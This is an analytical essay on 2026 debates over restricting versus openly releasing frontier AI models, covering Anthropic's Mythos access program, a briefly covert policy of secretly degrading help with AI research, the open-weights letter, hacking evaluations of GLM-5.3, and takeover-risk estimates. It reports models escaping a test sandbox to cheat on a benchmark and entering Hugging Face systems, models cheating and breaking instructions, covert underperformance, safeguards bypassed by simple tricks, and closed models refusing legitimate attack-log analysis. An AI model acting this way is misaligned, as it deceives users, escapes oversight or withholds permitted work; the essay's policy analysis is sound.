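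The expected link between fear of concentrated power and support for open release does not hold for hacking. Forethought recommended in 2025 that companies share strong hacking abilities first with the people who secure critical systems, and only later with others. Otherwise, a small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else might break into an army's robots, disable some and use the rest to stage a coup. Repairing the most important systems early makes this harder. Glasswing followed much the same order, so a person who worries mainly about coups could support it even though it kept the best model from the public.

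Forethought, however, wanted AI companies, the military and the organizations that oversee AI developers to secure their systems first. Anthropic's initial partners were mostly large technology companies, along with a bank and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but a program designed to prevent a coup would probably have given more attention to the courts, the legislature and the armed forces.

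Forethought also wanted several parties to monitor how defenders used the model. Defenders have to look for flaws before they can fix them, so someone planning an attack can appear to be doing legitimate work. Forethought recommended that companies log this use, that several people review the logs with the help of AI, and that there be strong arguments that the model could not hack the monitoring system. Anthropic kept records and logged which of its employees looked at them. Its announcements did not assign any outside body to monitor the partners or Anthropic's own staff.

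Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports outside tests by the UK institute and by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. These tests help people judge a model before its release, but they reveal little about what someone inside the company does with it afterward.

Access through a company's service is also less reliable than the table suggests. Glasswing partners did not have the weights, so Anthropic could cut off any of them. In June it had to cut them all off from Mythos 5. They could probably still use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so the practical harm to defenders may have been small. But a president who wanted to stage a coup could issue a similar order, and the company's chief executive could cut off access for the same purpose without an order. Several trusted actors can check one another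 only if nobody can take the capability away from all of them. This is an argument for giving some trusted institutions their own copies of the weights, though each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

Both sides therefore accept that Anthropic had good reason to restrict Mythos at first. They disagree mainly about who should choose the recipients and who should monitor them.

### The hidden limit on AI research

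Fable 5 had another safeguard, which Anthropic described in its 319-page system card but left out of the launch announcement. If someone seemed to be using the model to develop frontier language models, it would deliberately give them weaker help without telling them. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording. To weaken the help, Anthropic could rewrite the user's request, steer the model's internal activity, or make a small change to its weights. The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that pre-train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

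Anthropic's stated reason comes close to the misalignment-first case for having few developers. It was concerned about speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It also said that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing that rule with safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. A company would have a motive to slow its rivals whether it believed all this or simply wanted to beat them.

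Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 that safety rules would concentrate power, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. He argued that the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy lent support to the idea that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Goldman reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also criticized it, so the criticism did not come only from supporters of open models.

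Anthropic apologized and changed the policy about a day after the release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation. Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible safeguard can also have a narrower target and block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic said it had made the wrong tradeoff.

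Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change at the front. According to the revised card, Anthropic either sends suspected requests to an Opus model and tells the user, or blocks them and gives a reason. A later section still describes the original method, which altered the model's abilities while the model was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

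After the reversal, the restriction remained but was no longer secret. Willison thought it would have been much better to drop the restriction. Howard's complaint still applies, because Anthropic's staff can use the model for work that the company blocks for outsiders. To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought recommends sharing strong AI research abilities with employees on several teams, auditors and safety institutes. Under that advice, no small group inside a company should have much better research tools than everyone else, though the company does not have to help its competitors.

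The hidden version also resembled a danger that Forethought had described a year earlier, in which a secretly loyal model reserves its best abilities for its principal by deliberately doing worse for everyone else. Fable 5 was not secretly loyal by Kwon and colleagues' definition, because Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day of release. Still, a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the policy had caused it. If Anthropic had said nothing, a change to 3 in every 10,000 requests might have gone unnoticed for a long time.

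Some accounts of the episode are slightly wrong. The Stimson Center says the hidden safeguard was against distillation, but Anthropic had promised from the start to tell users when it blocked distillation. Former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur suggested that the hidden limit would hamper the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. But Anthropic had said it would leave the vast majority of AI research alone, and ordinary medical work does not involve training a frontier language model, though outsiders had no good way to check the safeguard's effects while it was invisible.

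Konwinski thought the decision itself mattered less than the fact that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He argued that once a company controls access to the frontier, it can start to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He accepted that many people at the leading companies were thoughtful and well-intentioned, but did not think this was an adequate system of government.

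The episode supports him on this point. A company reduced the quality of other people's research tools on its own authority, and only its own restraint and fear of bad publicity limited how far it could go. The episode is weaker evidence for open weights, because public disclosure and an angry response changed the policy within days while the model remained closed.

### Proposals between secrecy and open release

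Some critics of Anthropic's role wanted an outside body to write the criteria for access. A company would have to justify each decision about access under published rules, and an independent regulator accountable to elected officials would supervise it. A government safety institute would have the right to test the strongest models and could ask the regulator to delay a release until defenders were ready. Under this plan, a dangerous model could still stay closed, but its developer would not decide alone who could use it.

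Anthropic has endorsed parts of this. In April it suggested that an independent organization with government and business members might eventually run projects like Glasswing. After the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Constellation Research similarly concluded from the shutdown that Washington was approving frontier models without a settled process.

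A regulator with the final say would also concentrate power, as Howard warned about licensing boards in 2023. Forethought tries to avoid this by spreading oversight among the executive branch, the legislature and independent auditors, with access for representatives of all major parties. More overseers make abuse harder to hide, but also slow decisions and make leaks more likely. Those delays and leaks could matter a great deal if rivals are only months behind.

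Anthropic has let more security teams apply for access but still decides who gets it. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved into a tier called Specialized Access. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, and it may help defenders whom Anthropic would have overlooked. Under the announced program, a team that Anthropic turns down still can't appeal to anyone outside the company.

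Asawa and Gonzalez want to change who does the research as well as who approves the releases. Companies currently decide which outside researchers may study their models, what they may study and when their access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez contrast this with medicine, where regulators, advisory bodies and independent scientists all help decide whether a company's drug is safe. Asawa and Gonzalez want new nonprofit institutions to train frontier researchers, advise governments, and study the inner workings of closed models under rules that the companies do not set. Governments, industry and philanthropists would guarantee permanent funding, so the institutions would not have to become businesses as some of today's AI companies did.

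Konwinski's research commons is more ambitious. It would give scientists from universities and industry enough computing power, money and technical support to work together at the frontier. He compares it with the early internet, which grew quickly because its designers kept the basic protocols open and anyone could build on them without permission. He also argues that openness is good for safety, because people in medicine and aviation made progress by finding and correcting one another's mistakes. But the comparison with the internet leaves out the main reason for restricting Mythos, which is that the model, unlike a communication protocol, could help someone break into a power grid.

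Cost is another difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and admits that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers toward methods those companies overlook. He also wants the commons to have access to the best existing models. Unless a law or long-term contract guaranteed that access, the commons would partly depend on the companies whose control he criticizes. If the commons built a model as capable as Mythos, it would have to decide who could use the model for hacking. A publicly accountable board might have a better claim to make that decision than Anthropic did, but it would still have to turn some people away.

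## The July 2026 letter on open weights and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic could decide who used a model like Mythos only until someone published the weights of an equally capable one. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it said rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to release the weights at the end of the month. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the news worried investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

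The administration was divided over open weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, White House adviser David Sacks publicly championed them, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

### The letter

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, published an open letter on July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, but not Anthropic.

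Much of the letter is about economics, and none of it mentions China. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, hospitals and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and protect customers from being locked into one supplier. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

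The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say closed models are not safe by default, because these models can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, while open weights let many people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks.

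An incident that same month gave them a good example, because the proposed ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to analyze an attack. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes.

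The incident should trouble people on both sides. The models that broke into Hugging Face during testing belonged to a company that keeps its best weights private, so closed weights gave Hugging Face no protection. But no human attacker told the models to break in. If models can do this on their own, people who fear AI takeover have more reason to want developers to be able to withdraw every copy.

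The argument about single points of failure also has a weakness, because thousands of companies that build on the same popular open model will share its hidden flaws. Several good models, open or closed, protect against this better than one open model that everybody uses.

### Who gains from open weights

Most of the signatories had a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips that people need to run their own models, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave rent out the hardware. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that do. Thousands of businesses would like to pay less for AI. On July 27 Nvidia followed the letter with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

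Axios suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This fits Nvidia, but it fits OpenAI and Google less well, since they signed the letter even though, like Anthropic, they mostly sell access to closed models. They may have signed because the letter doesn't require anyone to publish anything, so a company can praise open models while keeping its best ones private. Google may also have signed because it rents out computing power. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned publicly about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

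A few signatories, such as EleutherAI, Mozilla and Nathan Lambert's publication Interconnects AI, had less money at stake. EleutherAI and Mozilla had also defended openness since at least 2023. These signatures are better evidence of conviction than Nvidia's. But the letter discusses concentrated power mainly in terms of markets and critical suppliers. It contains no argument about coups, though someone who fears one could sign it.

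### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought the ban under discussion would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

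Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies.

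He proposes three measures:

1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips. A model's strength depends heavily on the computing power used to train it, and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei expects this to keep its models behind.
2. **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says it cannot put China ahead, but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier despite the chip controls.
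3. **Mandatory testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants China to take part, and thinks it might, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

Amodei thus mainly fears concentrated power, yet he wants to restrict access to chips rather than spread access to models. His reasoning makes sense if the feared group is a foreign government. Publishing American weights would not weaken an army that already had a better model, and it would give a weaker army a good model for free. Someone who fears an American president or the executives of an AI company has a reason to object to the same measures, because they would leave fewer organizations with AI strong enough to check whoever was ahead in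 the United States. The reply does not discuss that danger, which is central to Forethought's report on coups.

Despite their quarrel, the signatories and Amodei both oppose a blanket ban and want narrow legal remedies for distillation that breaks the law. They differ over when the government should act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. NTIA and MIRI had a similar disagreement in 2024 over whether to wait for evidence or act on forecasts.

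The same tests would also affect open and closed models differently. Suppose two models can both help an amateur hack a hospital, but a separate filter blocks such requests to the closed one. If testers examine each model as criminals could use it, the closed model may pass, but the open one will fail because its user can leave out the filter. A neutral rule could then amount to a ban on open weights for the most capable models. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models are riskier. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an outside research group, on training dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which might make open models safer. He does not specify what should happen to a model that fails.

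### The charge of self-interest

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business from cheap competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* adds that critics considered Anthropic poorly placed to object to distillation. The company complained that Chinese developers had trained models on Claude's answers, but it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

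Amodei answered that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He pointed to earlier writing where he took the same positions. His opposition to the ban is evidence in his favor, because a company that only wanted to get rid of cheap rivals would probably have supported it or kept quiet.

Self-interest can't be ruled out, though, because all three measures Amodei supports would help Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow down the Chinese developers who undercut Anthropic on price, and mandatory tests would probably be easiest for companies that already run many. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since chip controls cut it off from Chinese buyers. Because both sides have strong interests, there is good reason to examine their factual disagreement over whether wide access to strong models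 helps defenders or attackers more.

Anthropic had more support for its position on the pace of AI development. The day after Amodei's reply, the company joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap matters to this question because it is the time defenders have to repair flaws before open models can find them too.

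In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones and found a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. The easiest were tasks a data analyst might manage, and the hardest were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

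The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This is weaker evidence than the short tasks provide, because AISI has only a few ranges and a model may stall on one through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skills.

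Cost also matters, because attackers pay for computing power. At advertised prices, one long run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers then asked again.

These results have limits, most of which AISI states itself. The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, so those may be slightly stronger than they looked. AISI dated each model from its release, but companies use their best models internally before releasing them. It tested only hacking, so the estimate doesn't cover biology.

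AISI would not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and Kimi K3 did not match it. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets toward a working attack. CAISI reported a score of 32 percent, higher than that of GLM-5.2, which CAISI had called probably the best open model for hacking at its release. The leading American models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder. Moonshot's claim to rival the best closed models was therefore far from true for hacking, the ability that had alarmed people most.

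### GLM-5.3

On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a permissive license.

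This was a short version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos, chosen by an open developer. Z.ai nevertheless presented the model as a challenge to Mythos. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of leaving them to a few closed-model companies. That is a fair complaint about Glasswing, whose first members were mostly very large organizations. But two weeks is hardly enough time for partners to repair the world's software with a model, even if they can test it.

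In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's assessment of September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to a summary of the results in Vonk (2026), *Open weights, no brakes*. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In a harder test on 100 open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

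One of Anthropic's researchers also left GLM-5.3 working on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In Anthropic's simulations, simple tricks got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

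Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But CAISI had tested GLM-5.3 separately and, on September 17, called it the most capable open model for hacking. Anthropic's scores also make its own restricted model look less special. The table shows the result next to AISI's.

| Open model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
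| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |

An open model, GLM-5.3, repeated the April jump. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 took less than three.

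GLM-5.3 also raises a doubt about Amodei's second measure. Z.ai improved the model's hacking by having it practice, which doesn't require another company's outputs. Stopping distillation might have made GLM-5.3 weaker in general, but it might not have prevented its hacking ability.

### Replies to Anthropic's report

On October 6 Lambert replied that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of a known link is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But attackers rarely announce which software they used, and a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to trace it.

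Lambert soon had doubts. In late October, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called it "Black October". On October 25, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong about open models and cybersecurity. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called Black October the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. His best guess was that more people were working behind the scenes to patch the internet, and he thought the strain on emergency responders seemed to be a sign that the system was working.

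A burst of disclosures is ambiguous evidence. Defenders cause one when they find and report flaws, which was Glasswing's purpose, but attackers can use the disclosures to find targets before everyone has installed the fixes. Reports of damage are also hard to interpret. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a loss of $6.34 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several technology companies, alongside disruptions with ordinary causes, such as a router upgrade that grounded flights. A list like this cannot show whether the attackers used an open model, a closed one or none.

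Others accept the danger but blame the restrictions on closed models. Saxe made this argument about the previous model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argued that attackers could now run long hacking tasks on their own machines, where no company could watch them, while defenders could not get Mythos. Saxe also expected a black market to grow around such models. On this view, the worst policy is to hold back closed models after open ones have nearly caught up, because the restriction binds only people who obey it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, similarly concluded in June that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious hackers.

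Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in testing by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions. Closed models also cheat, as Hugging Face had learned, but Z.ai cannot correct the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people have downloaded.

### Attackers or defenders?

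None of this directly measures whether attackers or defenders gain more. AISI and Anthropic tested what open models can do in an attack, but defenders can use the same models to find flaws. The advantage then depends on how fast each side can act on a flaw. An attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to find it, write a fix and get everyone to install it.

Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in April, the maintainers publish a fix immediately, and a hospital takes nine months to install it. If an open model can exploit the flaw after five months, the hospital is exposed for the remaining four. A bank that installs the fix within a week is never exposed. A gap of about five months therefore helps organizations with good security staff much more than it helps the rest. More open models would help the hospital only if somebody there knew how to use them.

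The signatories are right that some defenders need models they can run themselves, as Hugging Face's experience shows. Vetted access to closed models is a partial substitute, but a company has to arrange it before an attack, and Anthropic's customers had learned in June that access can end suddenly. Amodei seems right that wide access does not necessarily favor defenders. It probably favors attackers in the first months after an open model reaches a new level of hacking ability, but it could favor defenders over several years if AI removes software flaws faster than programmers create them.

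Amodei's position is stronger in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Giving defenders equally capable tools would not make up for how long vaccines take. Screening DNA orders would help only where it is already in place.

Some researchers are trying to make the choice less stark by training models without hazardous data or making safeguards hard to remove, according to MIT Technology Review's coverage, summarized in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). But a recent study found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering. Many experts in the coverage favored staged release. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on withholding some models, said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

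### What a ban could achieve

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The files themselves are a poor chokepoint because they are easy to copy and store. At four bits per parameter, a compressed copy of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, would take up 160 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. A government could fine American companies that used the model, but it couldn't find every copy, especially those abroad.

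The better chokepoints come earlier, when a developer needs chips to train the model or wants to train it on a rival's outputs. Another may come later, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and a government can regulate the companies that rent it out. Such regulation would hinder a big criminal business more than one patient hacker, because Meta's largest open model already runs on two high-end desktop computers.

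A ban on business use would still keep American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, and would reduce the damage if someone had planted a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a Chinese model. Those are real benefits, but they have little to do with terrorists. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

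Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks a ban would also be a mistake because most of the capable open models are Chinese, and people in other countries would keep using them. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models and share the methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and favor such models in its own purchases. Closed-model companies could sell open developers the right to distill their models.

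Hedlin also thinks this would make an agreement with China easier. If only China publishes frontier weights, an American proposal to regulate them looks like an attempt to hold back a competitor, but if both countries publish them, regulation would require both to give something up. But the plan depends on someone inventing safeguards that users can't remove. Without them, a subsidized open model would add to the danger.

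### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

An American ban would matter much less if the Chinese government stopped its companies from releasing their best weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government could do this but has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July 17 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster points out that Xi then called for keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended with a warning about loss of control.

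China has good reasons to keep releasing open models. These models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, brought attention to startups that need investors, and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies short of chips, because customers run the models on their own hardware.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity at several points, the models have some political restrictions built into their weights, and the strongest ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a change. When Webster wrote this in mid-August, the government had evidently not considered any open model dangerous enough to stop.

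GLM-5.3 came out soon afterward with public weights, so the government did not stop that one either. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese developers are becoming more cautious, but they had not closed their models by late September, when Hedlin still named models from four Chinese developers among the leading open ones. Closing them would affect many countries besides the United States, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses what this would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign supplier. A government that relies on free Chinese models could keep the copies it has, but those would soon become outdated.

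### Activists under authoritarian rule

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy in November, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that open models protect dissidents. Gladstein imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. She may not even be able to pay, since closed services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, the plan stays there.

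The foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI, and Gladstein has seen them build tools to organize protests more securely, help prisoners' families and communicate when the internet is down. He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants activists need.

The essay overstates the top American AI companies' opposition to open weights. OpenAI and Google had signed the July letter, and Anthropic had rejected a ban. Webster's account of China suggests another difficulty. In a heavily monitored country, a dissident may find it easier to write the plan than to reach other people through channels that the police watch. The strongest open models also come from China, whose surveillance Gladstein fears most, and Chinese censorship is partly built into them, although users can retrain them.

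Gladstein and Amodei both fear what authoritarian governments could do with AI. Gladstein would give the people living under those governments models that nobody can take away, and Amodei would deny the governments chips. A country could adopt both policies. A model that drafts leaflets, edits video and writes simple software does not have to be able to break into a browser, and Amodei does not object to publishing weak models. The policies would start to conflict if activists came to need models strong enough to fail the tests Amodei proposes. For example, an assistant that can protect a group against state hackers needs to know a lot about hacking.

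## Takeover-focused writers who decline to oppose open weights

Some writers who worry most about an AI takeover have advised against campaigns opposing open models, although such campaigns would seem most likely to attract people who fear a takeover, as Holly Elmore's did in 2023. The clearest case is Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety work. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent.

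### Greenblatt's advice

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Other companies seemed likely to have such models already or to have them soon, and some companies publish their models' weights. The next month, Greenblatt asked in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025) whether people should campaign against publishing the weights of models this capable.

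He estimated that open models at this level would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, but thought they would probably do more good than harm by making a later takeover less likely. He would not campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain benefit. But he thought that people who mainly fear takeover should not campaign against them either. By campaigning he meant things like lobbying and writing op-eds. He had no objection to people saying that a release seemed unacceptably dangerous.

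This advice is partly tactical, because open models are popular with several important groups and opposing them makes enemies. MIRI had wanted to set an early precedent against releasing dangerous models, but Greenblatt thought this would mean a big fight for a fairly small gain, over a demand the campaigners only half believed in.

He did want people to hold companies to their promises. If a company published a model above some danger threshold after saying it would not, he wanted critics to point out the broken promise without claiming that the release was harmful on balance, because he thought it probably wasn't. Such criticism could still keep some weights closed, since a company that has promised not to publish a dangerous model can satisfy these critics only by keeping it private or openly arguing for a change of policy.

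Greenblatt was also uncomfortable with companies making the choice. He thought publishing a model likely to be this dangerous would be an aggressive, unilateral act unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had approved it.

### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

The estimate compares two worlds. In one, developers publish models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In the other, such models exist only behind good safeguards. The 100,000 is an average. In most years there would be few extra deaths, but in a rare year there could be millions.

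Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But an added chance of 0.1 percent means only 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 percent, or the rest would have to come from worse pandemics or other attacks. Greenblatt does say that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the total deaths, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do, but he doesn't show how much either adds.

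One reader compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.4 million deaths a year, and Greenblatt's 100,000 would add roughly 4 percent. The comparison makes the estimate easier to grasp but can't show whether it is right, because the great majority of the historical deaths came from natural outbreaks.

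The most uncertain input is how many people would attempt an attack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Another reader made a similar point about terrorism, where plenty of cheap and devastating methods go unused. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists and that this greatly reduces the risk, but replied that his low probabilities require only a small number of slightly competent attempts. He believed his estimate was similar to those of experts in the field, though the formal models he knew of were not public.

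Greenblatt also estimated that, at $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, or roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of world economic output. He doubted that publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, would bring ordinary benefits that large. The case for release therefore has to depend on how it would affect later, larger dangers.

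### How much a release would have to help

Greenblatt doesn't say how large that effect must be, and the break-even calculation here is not his, though it uses his estimate of deaths. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, preventing 100,000 expected deaths requires lowering its probability by 0.00125 percentage points (100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000). A release would have to lower the probability by that much for each year of added deaths.

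Greenblatt does not assume that a takeover kills everyone. He expects AI takeover and other sources together to kill perhaps 20 percent of people. If the chance of takeover is 30 percent, a takeover would then kill at most two-thirds of humanity on average. This raises the break-even cut in takeover risk to at least 0.0019 percentage points, or from 30 percent to about 29.998 percent.

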